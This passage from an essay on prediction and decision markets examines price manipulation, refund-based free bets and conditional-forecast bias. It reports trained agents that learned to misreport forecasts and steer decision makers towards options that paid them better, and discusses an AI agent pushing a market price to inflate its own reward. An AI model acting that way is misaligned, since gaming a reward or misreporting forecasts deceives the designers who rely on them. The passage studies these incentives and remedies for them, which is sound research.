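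In historical cases, nobody knows what the price would have done without the attack. If a candidate's friends buy heavily and the price rises and then falls, the fall may be a correction or a response to bad news. Camerer's bets on horse races don't have this problem, but a race is over quickly and experienced bettors probably agree roughly on the odds.

### Random bets on Manifold

In each of 817 Manifold markets, Rasooly and Rozzi chose at random whether to bet until the price rose five percentage points, bet until it fell five points, or do nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Because the choice was random, any lasting gap between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down was an effect of the bets.

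They ran a smaller follow-up on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, and pushed prices up or down by four points. The table shows the average gap between markets pushed up and markets pushed down, in percentage points.

| Currency | Time since the bets | Gap at the start | Gap left | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play money | 1 week | 10 | 7.5 | 25% |
| Play money | 30 days | 10 | 6.9 | 31% |
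| Play money | 60 days | 10 | 5.6 | 44% |
| Redeemable | 1 day | 8 | 5.9 | 27% |
| Redeemable | 6 days | 8 | 4.6 | 42% |

Other traders pushed prices partway back, mostly in the first week, but more than half of the effect remained after two months. The 60-day figure includes 46 markets that had already settled. Without them, 41% of the effect was reversed. The long-run estimates are imprecise, but the 95% confidence interval at 60 days runs from about 18% reversed to about 71%, which rules out a full recovery.

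(The play money wasn't worthless, since users could turn it into donations to charity. When Manifold announced that it would cut the donation value by a factor of ten, the number of donations to the most popular charity rose more than a hundredfold over the following week, while users could still donate at the old value.)

#### What made markets harder to move

After a week, markets with some trading in the 24 hours before the bet had reversed 51% of the push, compared with 19% for inactive markets. Markets with more traders than the median had reversed 33%, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets whose question also had a forecast on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, had reversed 47%, compared with 23% for those without one. Only the difference between active and inactive markets was statistically significant at the 5% level. These features weren't assigned at random, so something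 else about the markets may explain the differences.

Prices seemed to recover faster in markets that used redeemable currency, but those markets were also busier. Among markets with recent trading, prices had reversed 43% of the push in the redeemable markets and 51% in the play-money ones, so there is little sign that real money sped up the recovery.

A manipulated price would probably be slow to recover in a contract on a single plan with five traders and no outside forecast. To provide a forecast, the designer could ask someone with no stake in the price to estimate the plan's chance of approval, and then publish the estimate.

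#### Why prices recover only partly

Rasooly and Rozzi explain the partial recovery with a model in which each trader has a limited amount of money and their own belief about the event. After a push upwards, every trader wants to hold fewer contracts that pay if the event happens, or more that pay if it doesn't, which moves the price back towards where it started. But no trader wants to bet everything on being right, so they limit how much they trade and the price recovers only partly.

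In the simulations, 11 traders with widely spread beliefs reversed 40% of a five-point push, and 61 traders reversed 82%. Traders who took the market price as their own belief reversed none of it. A manipulated price can therefore last even if no one keeps trading to hold it there, because people who assume the price already reflects what others know have no reason to trade against it. An outside forecast helps because it gives them another number to compare the price with.

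The experiment may understate what a determined manipulator could do, since Rasooly and Rozzi placed only one bet in each market and an agent could keep buying. It may also overstate how well larger pushes would work, since they could look suspicious. Busy markets on large exchanges are not clearly safer once somebody has paid to move the price. Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that a push of a given size would last longer there because it costs more to undo. They also suggest that traders might take such an expensive trade as a sign of good information, but nobody has tested either idea.

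*Crowds Believe in You* (2026) covers markets closer to the panel case. It reports that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and points out that a distortion can last if few informed traders trade against it. Friends of someone training for a marathon may enjoy betting on success, while a stranger has little reason to find out whether the person is likely to fail. The market for an AI agent's plan could have the same imbalance even if no one manipulates it.

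### A simulated wealthy trader

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market with one very rich trader whose valuation was wrong. Such a trader behaves much like an agent with a stake in the price, since both buy until the price is well above what the evidence supports. The rich trader shifted the price in proportion to its share of the market's money. The shift was temporary, but was larger and lasted longer when other traders followed the market price or were slow to learn.

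Each ordinary trader in the simulation updates an estimate $V$ by

$$V_{t+1} = (1-s)\,M_t + s\,V_t$$

where $M_t$ is a new, noisy reading of public opinion and *s* is the trader's stubbornness. At the simulation's average *s* of 0.3, a trader whose estimate is ten points too high is on average three points too high after one step and about one point too high after two. At an *s* of 0.9, the error is still nearly five points after seven steps.

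In this model, the price recovers because every trader gets new information at each step, whether or not the price is right. Opinion polls provide such information in election markets, but in the panel case there may be no news about the plan between its submission and the verdict. Traders who have come to accept a price of 0.70 would then receive nothing that could correct them.

### How long the price has to recover

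Researchers usually judge a prediction market by whether its forecasts match the final outcomes, but a price used as a reward has to be right when the designer reads it. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) found 44,976 occasions in 2024 and 2025 when a Polymarket price moved at least five points during heavy one-sided trading. They don't claim that any of these were manipulation, and many may have been responses to news. They point out that a market can be accurate on average and still spend hours or days at a price that one-sided trading produced.

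The bitcoin contracts that Dai and colleagues studied are an extreme case. When traders pushed bitcoin's price in the last ten seconds of a contract, the price started to move back within the next ten seconds, but the contract had already settled. In windows where the contract had been near even odds, about a quarter of the push was reversed in that time. When the push went against a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows.

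Contrary to Hanson and Oprea's conclusion, manipulation makes the settlement price less informative in Dai and colleagues' model of this market. The informed trader in that model already knows what the asset is worth, so higher profits can't pay for more research. In the panel case, traders can do research, but it takes time, and someone who sees a suspicious order at 11:59 can't read the plan by noon.

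The designer can give counter-traders more time by stopping the agent from trading well before the reading. Suppose they then reverse the same share of its push as traders did in the main Manifold experiment. The agent keeps its contracts until the verdict, so its expected loss depends only on how far it pushed, while its reward depends on how much of the push is left. With *w* = $50, *b* = $100 and a correct price of 0.60, this gives:

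| Wait between the last trade and the reading | Share of the push left | Price the agent pushes to | Error when the designer reads the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.70 | 10 points |
| 1 week | 75% | 0.68 | 6 points |
| 60 days | 56% | 0.66 | 3.5 points |

Waiting 60 days before reading the price helps in two ways, because the agent pushes the price less and other traders reverse part of the push. But 60 days is a third of the time until the verdict, and the designer chose a price to avoid waiting. The delay also doesn't help if the agent can place another order just before the reading, or get someone else to place it.

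A much shorter wait could be enough if counter-traders were quick. To correct the price quickly, they would need to know which orders came from the agent, have enough money to outlast it, stand to earn more than their time is worth, and have their own way of judging the plan. If only the agent can tell whether the plan is good, other traders can correct for the push they expect from *w*, but they have no basis for correcting anything beyond that until the panel rules.

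## Markets on several options when only one is tried

With a single plan, a trader who pushes the price too far expects to lose money when the panel gives its verdict. This protection disappears when a designer runs a decision market on several plans and adopts the one with the highest price. The market refunds all trades on the other plans, because nobody will find out what the panel would have said about them. A trader who makes a false bet against a plan therefore loses no money if the bet stops the plan from being adopted.

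Take a stronger plan with a 0.60 chance of approval and a weaker one with a 0.45 chance, each trading at the correct price on a logarithmic market maker with *b* = $100. A trader who wants the designer to adopt the weaker plan can do it in two ways:

| Trade | Cash needed | What happens to the trade | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the weaker plan up to 0.61 | $34.38 | It stands, because the weaker plan goes ahead | $5.22 |
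| Bet against the stronger plan until it falls to 0.44 | $31.02 | The market refunds it, because the stronger plan doesn't go ahead | $0 |

The manipulator can lose money on the bet against the stronger plan only if that plan is still chosen. If other traders push its price back to 0.60 before the decision, the plan goes ahead and the manipulator expects to lose $5.15. The traders who corrected the price expect to gain that amount, but they have to buy enough to change the decision. If the stronger plan's price still ends up below the weaker plan's, they get a refund and make no profit.

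### Blocking an option for free

Someone with a lot of money could use refunds to block a policy indefinitely. They bet that policy X will end badly, the price of X falls, and the government doesn't try it. Because X wasn't tried, the market refunds their money, and they can make the same bet the next time X comes up. Nobody finds out whether they were wrong. It is unclear how serious this would be in practice, because a rival with as much money could bet the other way.

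The same thing can happen inside a single AI system. Scott Garrabrant describes it as an obstacle for agents that make decisions using a logical inductor, an algorithm that runs an internal market in which simulated traders bet on mathematical claims. Suppose such an agent can take either five dollars or ten. Let *A* be the amount it takes and $U = A/10$ the value it gets. The agent takes five if

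$$E[U \mid A=5] > E[U \mid A=10]$$

and otherwise takes ten. The correct estimates are 0.5 and 1, so it should take ten. But suppose a trader in the internal market bets that taking ten would be worth 0, and has enough money to bring that estimate below 0.5. The agent takes five, the market cancels all bets about taking ten, and the trader can repeat the bet with the same money. This is one version of what decision theorists call the "5 and 10" problem.

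A commenter on Garrabrant's post explains that the trader loses money only if the agent actually takes ten some of the time. It isn't enough for the market to give that choice some probability.

One suggested solution is to have traders bet on policies instead of on predictions about them. The system then picks a policy at random, in proportion to the money behind each one. If $600 backs one policy and $400 backs another, the first has a 60% chance of being picked. The further the chosen policy's result falls short of the best possible result, the more money its backers lose to the backers of the other policies. A rich trader can still make a good policy less likely to be picked by backing a bad one, but loses money whenever the system picks the bad one.

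This scheme resembles EXP3, a standard algorithm for learning from repeated choices when only the chosen option's result is visible. But under this scheme, backing a policy is risky even for someone who knows exactly what will happen. If the best available policy achieves only 80% of the best possible result, its backers lose money each time the system picks it. Another suggestion is to run both kinds of market, choosing a policy based on the money behind each one and using the conditional prices only to reduce noise in the results.

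### Why an accurate forecaster may lie

A forecaster with no stake in the decision may also want to change it. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example that Hudson retells. Option 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and option 2 with probability 0.25. One forecaster knows both numbers and reports a probability for each option. The decision maker takes the option with the higher reported chance of success and pays the forecaster by the logarithmic score for that option alone.

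| Report for option 1 | Report for option 2 | Option taken | Score the forecaster expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (true) | 0.25 (true) | 1 | −0.69 |
| 0.20 (false) | 0.25 (true) | 2 | −0.56 |

The lie earns a higher reward because option 2, which fails three times out of four, is easier to predict than option 1, which fails half the time. Nobody checks the false report about option 1, since the decision maker doesn't try that option.

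An honest forecaster who gives an option probability *q* expects a score of

$$q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

The forecaster's expected score is lowest when *q* is 0.5 and rises towards zero as *q* approaches 0 or 1, so an option that is almost certain to fail is as good for the forecaster as one that is almost certain to succeed. In the panel case, a plan with a 5% chance of approval has an expected score of −0.20, while a plan with a 60% chance has one of −0.67.

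Hudson gives a medical example in which a type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. An honest forecaster expects a score of −0.33 if the hospital withholds the care and −0.50 if the hospital provides it. The forecaster therefore does better by falsely reporting that the care would raise the risk above 90%. The hospital then withholds the care, and the forecast of 90% without it is accurate.

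Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always takes the best-looking option, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this. A rule that pays more for good outcomes can prevent it, at least with a single forecaster. For example, a forecaster who reports a chance $p$ for the option taken could receive $2p-p^2$ if it succeeds and $-p^2$ if it fails. An honest forecaster who believes the chance is $q$ expects to receive $q^2$, which is 0.25 for option 1 and about 0.06 for option 2, so the forecaster also wants the better option.

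The decision maker has to specify what counts as a good outcome, which Hudson notes is often difficult. It is easy in the panel case, where the good outcome is the panel's approval, but the forecaster would then profit from winning over the judges.

This remedy also fails in a market, where each trader earns only the change in score. If the previous forecast was *r*, the same rule gives an honest trader an expected payment of $(q-r)^2$. This payment depends only on how wrong the previous forecast was, so the trader wants the decision maker to take whichever option has the most mispriced contract.

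*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) gives the example of a project manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert knows the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert corrects A's price and leaves B's alone, the manager hires B, and the market refunds the trades on A. If the expert also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert gets paid for correcting A's price.

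### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues propose that the decision maker choose at random, with some chance for every option, and divide every payment by the probability of the option chosen. Let $d_a$ be the probability of choosing option *a*, and let $s_a$ be what a trader would expect to earn on that option in an ordinary prediction market. The trader's total expected payment is

$$\sum_a d_a\,\frac{s_a}{d_a}=\sum_a s_a$$

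The probabilities cancel, so the trader expects the same payment whichever option is the favourite and has nothing to gain by changing it.

Suppose the manager hires the developer with the higher price 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. With a logarithmic market maker and *b* = $100, the expert expects to earn:

| What the expert does | Manager always hires the favourite | Manager hires the favourite 90% of the time |
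|---|---|---|
| Corrects A's price and leaves B's alone | $0 | $2.16 |
| Corrects A's price and pushes B's down to 69% | $2.16 | −$0.91 |

Under the random rule, the honest expert gets paid for the correction only one time in ten, but at ten times the rate. The false trade on B now costs $3.07 on average, because the manager sometimes hires B anyway and the loss is then multiplied by ten.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the market can't strictly reward honesty unless every option has some chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an option that the decision maker will never choose, any given report has the same expected payment for both, so no payment rule can make honesty strictly best for each of them. The 5 and 10 problem has the same requirement, where the agent has to take the ten dollars some of the time.

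#### What random choice costs

The decision maker sometimes has to take an option that the market considers worse. In the hiring example, this only lowers the chance of finishing on time from 80% to 79%. Having to do this matters much more if one of the options is dangerous.

The decision maker can make bad choices rarer only by accepting larger possible payouts. If an ordinary market with *b* = $100 opens at 0.50, the market maker can lose at most $69. If the decision maker chooses an option that had a 10% chance of being chosen, the possible loss is $693, and at a 0.1% chance it is about $69,000. The possible loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, though the average payment stays the same.

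Chen and colleagues suggest starting from a budget. The favourite gets whatever probability is left after each other option gets just enough to keep its largest possible payout within the budget. With $1,000 and the same markets, each option might need a chance of about 6.9%. The favourite then gets 93% if there are two options, but only 38% if there are ten. With fifteen options, no rule fits the budget.

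Rare choices with very large payments are also a poor source of training data. Hudson points out that the amount of data needed grows without limit as the probabilities shrink. An agent might go a thousand rounds before receiving any reward for a forecast about an option with a 0.1% chance of being chosen.

Traders also have to believe that the decision maker will follow the random draw. A manager who has just seen that one developer is much better will want to hire that developer, and Chen and colleagues concede that the promise to choose at random isn't credible. If traders expect the manager to ignore the draw, they have the same reason to lie as before. A program that chooses between an AI agent's plans could keep the promise more easily than a manager could, although its operators might still stop a plan they thought was harmful.

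#### Contracts without refunds

Wang and Pfeiffer's version works like the earlier fix for random panel reviews. The market doesn't refund contracts on options that aren't tried, and a winning contract on an option that had a 10% chance of being tried pays $10 instead of $1.

This removes the free bet described at the start of the section. A trader who spends $31.02 to push the stronger plan's price down from 0.60 to 0.44 reduces the plan's chance of adoption to 10%. The trader then loses the full $31.02 nine times out of ten. The rest of the time, each contract may pay $10, which reduces the average loss to $5.15.

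But the market maker's possible loss is no longer limited. A trader can buy one contract on approval and one on rejection for $1 in total, and the pair pays $10 if the decision maker chooses that plan and nothing otherwise. Buying the pair doesn't move the price, and the market maker has to sell as many pairs as traders want. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on this risk.

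#### Traders who care which option wins

The proof that random choice works assumes that traders care only about their payments from the market. An agent whose reward also rises when the designer adopts its plan can still gain by manipulating prices. If the agent submitted the weaker plan, pushing down the stronger plan's price costs it $5.15 on average and raises its own plan's chance of adoption from 10% to 90%. The agent therefore gains from the manipulation if adoption is worth more than about $6.44 to it.

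Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, study groups whose members both forecast the results of a decision and care which option wins. Members might give false forecasts to get the option they want, or vote for an option because their forecasts about it will pay well. In the proposed mechanism, members first make forecasts, then buy votes at a cost that rises with the square of the number bought. The mechanism then picks an option at random, and options with more votes are more likely to be picked. Every option has some chance, so the mechanism can divide forecast payments by the probability that the chosen option would be picked, as Chen and colleagues do.

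For two options, the paper proves that the group gets close to the best possible total benefit when no member has a large share of the stakes. Let *T* be that best possible total divided by the most that any one member stands to gain. The upper bound on the shortfall, as a fraction of the best possible total, shrinks in proportion to $T^{-2/5}$, so making it ten times smaller requires a *T* about 300 times larger. The guarantee is therefore weak for a small market in which one agent has most of the stakes.

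### Agents trained in a simulated decision market

*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) reports an early direct test of learning agents whose reward comes from a decision market. A decision maker must choose one of two urns and wants a red one. Two thirds of the balls in a red urn are red, compared with one third in a blue urn. The decision maker starts with a probability that each urn is red. Each agent privately draws a ball, revises both probabilities and passes them on. After the last agent, the decision maker chooses an urn, learns its colour, and rewards each agent for how much it improved the logarithmic score of the forecast it received. The agents started with random settings and learned by reinforcement learning.

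In one set of runs, the decision maker chose the more promising urn 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, and divided rewards by the probability of the choice it made. Groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 agents all learned to forecast accurately. Their final forecasts were about as good as those of a single agent that saw every ball, and larger groups didn't need more training. The decision maker did somewhat worse than an ideal one because it sometimes chose the less promising urn on purpose.

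#### One agent when the best-looking urn always wins

The researchers then had the decision maker always choose the urn with the higher forecast. A single agent learned to report honestly in most runs, but in some it learned to under-report. In those runs, if it drew a red ball from the first urn, it reported that urn's probability accurately but lowered its report for the second.

Suppose the first urn starts at 50% and the second at 70%. A red ball from the first urn raises its probability to 67%. If the agent reports this honestly, the decision maker chooses the second urn, about which the agent has learned nothing, and the agent earns no reward. If the agent instead lowers the second urn's probability to 66%, the decision maker chooses the first urn and the agent earns a reward for the new information.

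The agents learned this trick only for red balls. A blue ball would lower the first urn's forecast to 33%, so the agent would have to lower the second urn's forecast from 70% to below 33%. A smaller lie wouldn't change the choice and would only make the forecast less accurate, so gradual training pushed the agents away from it. Wang and Pfeiffer expect that a method that searches more widely could find better strategies. A language model that can work out the payment rule might also find the larger lie, but the study didn't test one.

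#### Three agents when the best-looking urn always wins

With three agents, the first learned to over-report both urns. The other two corrected its over-reporting, and the final forecasts were as accurate as under the 90/10 rule. The first agent earned far more than the others, whereas all three earned similar amounts under the 90/10 rule.

A simplified case shows why over-reporting pays. Suppose each urn is equally likely to be red or blue, the first agent knows nothing more, and later agents will find out the colours exactly. The decision maker then gets a red urn unless both are blue, so the chosen urn is red three times out of four. The first agent's reward depends only on the chosen urn, so its best report is 75% for each, even though the true chance for each is 50%. (For a similar reason, a conditional price can mislead even if everyone is honest, since it partly reflects why the decision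 maker took the option.)

If a designer based the reward on the price after the first agent had traded, the reward would be too high. Using the price after the last agent had traded would fix this in the simulation, but only because the later agents had their own information and could correct the forecast without limit.

These agents were very simple. Each had twelve adjustable numbers, no budget limit, and no stake in which urn the decision maker chose beyond its own score. Their accurate final forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a market would forecast well if a rich trader wanted to block an option, or if one agent knew much more than the others.

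### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's joint scoring lets the decision maker always take the best option without choosing at random. Two or more forecasters each predict the result of every option. Once the decision maker has taken option *a* and seen what happens, forecaster *i* receives

$$S_i=s(p_{i,a})-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s(p_{j,a})$$

where *n* is the number of forecasters and $s(p_{j,a})$ is the ordinary score for forecaster *j*'s prediction about that option. Each forecaster's payment is thus their own score minus the average of everyone else's, and the payments always add up to zero.

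An easier option raises everyone's score. A forecaster who steers the decision towards one gains nothing, because the others' scores rise too.

When the forecasters disagree about an option, the decision maker believes the most optimistic of them. In the Othman and Sandholm example with two forecasters, the second of whom is honest, the first can expect the following:

| First forecaster's report | Option taken | First forecaster's score | Second forecaster's score | First forecaster's payment |
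|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Option 1 lowered to 0.20 | 1 | −0.92 | −0.69 | −0.22 |
| Option 2 raised to 0.60 | 2 | −0.81 | −0.56 | −0.25 |

One forecaster can no longer stop the decision maker from taking option 1 by understating it, because the second forecaster still gives it 0.50. If a forecaster overstates option 2 enough to get it chosen, the decision maker tries it and finds out that the forecast was too high. If both forecasters understate option 1 at 0.20, the decision maker takes option 2 and both earn zero. Either could then earn 0.22 by telling the truth about option 1, so the lie lasts only if they collude.

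This also prevents a rich trader from blocking a policy by betting against it. In an ordinary market, a large enough bet against a policy lowers its price, but here one pessimist can't outweigh a single forecaster who thinks the policy would work.

A decision maker may be reluctant to believe the optimist, since doing so ignores half of what two forecasters report. Hudson proves that averaging the forecasts also works with two forecasters, provided that the decision maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With three or more, averaging can fail because they might all underrate the best option by so much that none of them could raise its average enough alone to get it chosen. The decision maker could also pick one forecaster at random and take the option that looks best in that forecaster's report.

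Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition guarantees honest conditional forecasts, so such forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident.

The method can handle a long list of plans. The decision maker can split the list in half, ask what would happen if the final choice came from each half, keep the better half and repeat. This takes ten comparisons for 1,024 plans. One comparison can be enough if another forecaster first predicts which plan will win and the decision maker compares that plan with all the rest.

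#### Assumptions

The main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. In a real market, traders know different things, and the market is usually there to combine what they know. The proofs also cover only equilibria, where no forecaster can do better by changing their own report, and don't show that training will reach one. Finally, they assume that forecasters care only about their scores. If a forecaster is an agent that also gains when the designer adopts its plan, subtracting the other forecasters' scores doesn't remove that gain.

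Forecasts about options that the decision maker doesn't take may still be wrong. If a forecast is very inaccurate, another forecaster may be able to profit by getting that option chosen, but small errors can remain. The decision maker can get honest forecasts about more options by choosing among them at random. This random choice can exclude every option that the decision maker would refuse if they knew the truth, which Chen and colleagues' method doesn't allow.

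#### Experiments

Hudson tested the method in a small artificial environment with eight options, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The decision maker chose at random, with a higher chance of picking options with better forecasts, and training gave the models credit for any effect their forecasts had on the choice.

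Models trained on the ordinary score learned to steer the decision maker towards predictable options. They became the most accurate about the chosen option, but their forecasts across all the options improved early and then got worse, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, both the forecasts and the results kept improving. This happened both when a model competed against an exact copy of itself and when small random changes made the two copies' forecasts differ.

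In another experiment, the models had already learned to steer. Scoring them jointly with slightly different copies removed this habit faster and more completely than just removing the reward for steering. Averaging the forecasts, changing the scoring rule or using more than two forecasters made no major difference.

Hudson also discusses a use close to the panel case, in which a developer trains an AI system to propose actions but can try only one proposal at a time, so it rewards the system according to the predicted result of each proposal. If the forecasters prefer predictable options, the system will learn to propose actions that are easy to predict instead of actions that the developer wants. Joint scoring alone isn't enough, because training also uses the forecasts for proposals that nobody tries. The developer would also have to choose at random among the acceptable proposals, so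 that the forecasters report honestly on all of them.

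## Agents that propose decisions and trade on their approval

In some decision markets, anyone can submit a proposal and collect money if it passes. An agent rewarded this way that can also trade in the deciding market can try to buy approval for its own proposal.

A few cryptocurrency organisations already use conditional markets to decide how to spend their treasuries. Each has a token whose price reflects what investors think the organisation is worth. When someone proposes a use for the treasury, traders buy and sell the token in two markets. Trades in the pass market stand only if the proposal passes, and trades in the fail market stand only if it fails. The proposal passes if the token's price is higher in the pass market than in the fail market by some margin, such as 2%.

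If the proposal passes, a proposer who values approval at *V* and has bought *n* tokens in the pass market gains

$$V - n\,(\text{price paid} - \text{what a token is then worth})$$

If the proposal fails, the market refunds the purchases and the proposer loses only the cost of submitting. The proposer therefore pays for pushing the price only when the push works, whereas the agent in the panel case pays even when other traders undo its push.

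The known proposers are people and companies, not trained AI agents, but an agent rewarded for getting proposals passed would face the same payoffs.

### Decision selection bias

The pass price can be misleading even if nobody manipulates it, because of decision selection bias. This bias is the difference between the outcome to expect on learning that a decision was made and the outcome the decision itself would cause.

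Suppose the agent's plan has an even chance of containing a hidden flaw. The panel would approve a sound plan 80% of the time and a flawed one 30% of the time, so adopting the plan today gives a 55% chance of approval. A rival plan has a 65% chance. The designer intends to have an engineer look for the flaw, and will adopt the agent's plan only if there isn't one. A conditional contract on the agent's plan is then worth $0.80, because traders get their money back whenever the plan is flawed. This price correctly reflects the chance of approval if the designer adopts the plan after the check. But if the designer skips the check and adopts the agent's plan because 0.80 is more than 0.65, the chance of approval is only 55%.

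Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which a board knows more than traders about whether to dismiss its chief executive. The traders' own information favours dismissal, but the conditional prices favour keeping the executive. Hanson built the example as a worst case and argues that prices rarely mislead this badly.

### Dynomight's coins

Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, thinks the problem is much more fundamental. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Each coin has a contract that pays $1 for heads. A day before the markets close, everyone learns which kind of coin B is. At the close, somebody flips the coin whose contract has the higher price and refunds trades on the other.

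Coin A is the better choice for anyone who has to commit early, but coin B's contract is worth more. If B turns out to be the heads coin, its price rises, somebody flips it, and the contract pays $1. If it is the tails coin, its price collapses and its buyers get their money back. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, allows for a chance $\alpha$ that the market still picks the wrong coin after the announcement, which makes the early price of B

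$$U=\frac{0.59\,(1-\alpha)}{0.59\,(1-\alpha)+0.41\,\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, that is 96 cents.

*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that a Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, ran this market and that coin B's price rose to about 90%. That price is consistent with traders seeing roughly a 14% chance of a wrong choice. The experiment confirmed Dynomight's prediction about early prices, but it didn't produce a bad decision, and Dynomight accepts that the prices were right by the time the market closed.

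So Dynomight changed the rules. Each day, a random number from 1 to 30 determines what happens. On a 1 the market closes immediately, on a 2 everyone learns what coin B is, and otherwise nothing happens. The market is now as likely to close before the news as after it, and coin B's contract is worth

$$\frac{\tfrac12(0.59)+\tfrac12(0.59)}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12(0.59)}\approx 0.74$$

until one or the other occurs. If the market closes first, it picks coin B, which has a 59% chance of heads, over coin A, which has 60%. That costs only one point, but coin B would also beat an ordinary coin that lands heads 73% of the time, and then the mistake costs 14 points.

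Changing the payouts doesn't help as long as the market refunds trades on options nobody takes. Two traders may agree about what happens in the cases where a coin gets flipped but disagree about all other cases. They will pay the same for the contract even though they disagree about what flipping the coin would do.

One reply is that a refund protects only traders whose purchases don't determine which coin is flipped. A trader whose purchase puts a coin in the lead will own contracts on a coin that gets flipped, so they should buy only if they think it is the better coin. Dynomight agrees that a trader who knows they are the last to trade has reason to be honest. But only one trader can be last, and a market is supposed to combine what many people know.

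### Hanson's replies

Hanson accepts that prices in both coin markets are badly biased, in the second market right up to the decision, and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He has discussed the bias since 1999. He thinks it arises only when traders set prices, new information then arrives, and somebody decides after that, and he advises against making decisions in that order.

Several of his remedies follow from this. The market can make the decision itself, or the decision-makers can trade on what they know. The organisation can announce exactly when the decision will come and measure prices over a short period just before it. If the right moment to decide is unknown, as in the second coin market, traders can choose at each possible moment between coin A, coin B and waiting. Waiting then has its own price, so the chance of good news later no longer inflates the price of coin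 B.

A short measuring period conflicts with the usual defence against manipulation, which is to average prices for long enough that counter-traders can respond. In early 2024, MetaDAO, the best-known organisation run by futarchy, averaged prices over ten days, according to Helius' *Futarchy and Governance*. News can arrive during those ten days, after people have traded.

Hanson's other remedy is to randomly reject about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass, since skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He says this should correct the estimates of what happens without a proposal, but the estimates of what happens with it may still be biased. Dynomight also accepts that randomness can fix the problem, and thinks conditional markets are worth having as one piece of evidence among others. The two mostly disagree about how often real decisions will resemble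 the coins, and how much must be given up to prevent that.

*Manifold becomes a battleground*, which first appeared in Manifold's newsletter, agrees with Hanson on this point. It calls the coin market artificial because traders knew the exact odds and knew that the answer would come out before the decision. It also describes a more favorable test in which Manifold's traders used conditional markets to choose their moves in rock paper scissors. They won a best-of-seven match 4–3, but a player choosing at random would win half of such matches, and the newsletter doesn't treat the result as serious evidence.

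### The bronze bull

Another critic argues that letting the market decide doesn't remove the bias. Suppose someone proposes a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity, and it would do slightly more harm than good. Traders may think a country approves such things only when its economy is strong, and so treat approval as good news about the economy.

Say the economy is equally likely to be strong, with national welfare at 100, or weak, with welfare at 50, and the bull would cost 2 either way. Traders expect the bull to pass 60% of the time in a strong economy and 40% of the time in a weak one. Then

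$$E[W\mid\text{pass}]=0.6(100)+0.4(50)-2=78$$

$$E[W\mid\text{fail}]=0.4(100)+0.6(50)=70$$

and the market favours the bull. The same reasoning can sink a useful bailout, because approving one suggests that a crisis is coming. The critic calls futarchy parasitic for this reason. Traders profit by using the vote to bet on the economy, and the public pays for the statue.

Random decisions help very little here unless they are frequent. If a coin toss replaces the market's choice 5% of the time, the chances of approval move from 60% and 40% to 59.5% and 40.5%, and the bull's apparent advantage falls only from 8 to 7.5.

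The weak point of the critic's model is that it assumes the 60% and 40% instead of deriving them from how people trade. If the market alone decides, and everyone can see its prices at the moment of decision, people learn nothing about the economy from approval that they couldn't already learn from the prices. The bias then arises only if traders commit money before they know what the decision will be. That is common when the rule averages prices over days, so the bull example is more a warning about slow markets than a proof that futarchy must fail.

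### Attacks by proposers

Hanson's claim that serious bias is rare applies to decisions that nobody designed to exploit such bias. A proposer can choose a proposal's wording, timing and terms. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026), a post on a research forum for the Ethereum blockchain, describes five ways to make a proposal pass without creating the value its price implies. The figures are invented to illustrate the attacks, and each example uses its own price scale.

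#### Holders who won't sell

A proposer asks for $1m from the treasury to pay their own consulting company for work the organisation doesn't need. The token trades at $1.00 in the fail market and would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed. To reach the 2% margin needed for approval, the proposer buys every token offered in the pass market at up to $1.02, overpaying by up to $0.04 on each.

| Tokens that others sell to the proposer | Overpayment | Proposer's gain if it passes |
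|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| 25 million | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| 30 million | $1,200,000 | −$200,000 |

The proposer needs $10.2m in cash to buy the 10 million tokens, but gets most of its value back in tokens.

Twenty-five million tokens is a lot for the other traders to sell. If the $1m payment is the only damage, a two-cent fall in the price implies that there are 50 million tokens, so the traders would have to sell half of them. Without the 2% margin, the proposer would overpay by only two cents per token and would break even only after buying all 50 million.

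Many holders won't sell, even if they dislike the proposal, because selling in the pass market means giving up their investment if it passes. Someone who privately values the token at $1.30, and thinks the payment would reduce that to $1.27, would rather put up with the payment than sell at $1.02. Letting outsiders sell tokens they don't own brings in more opposition, but these sellers lose money if the proposal turns out better than it looked. The attack therefore works best for proposals that do only mild harm.

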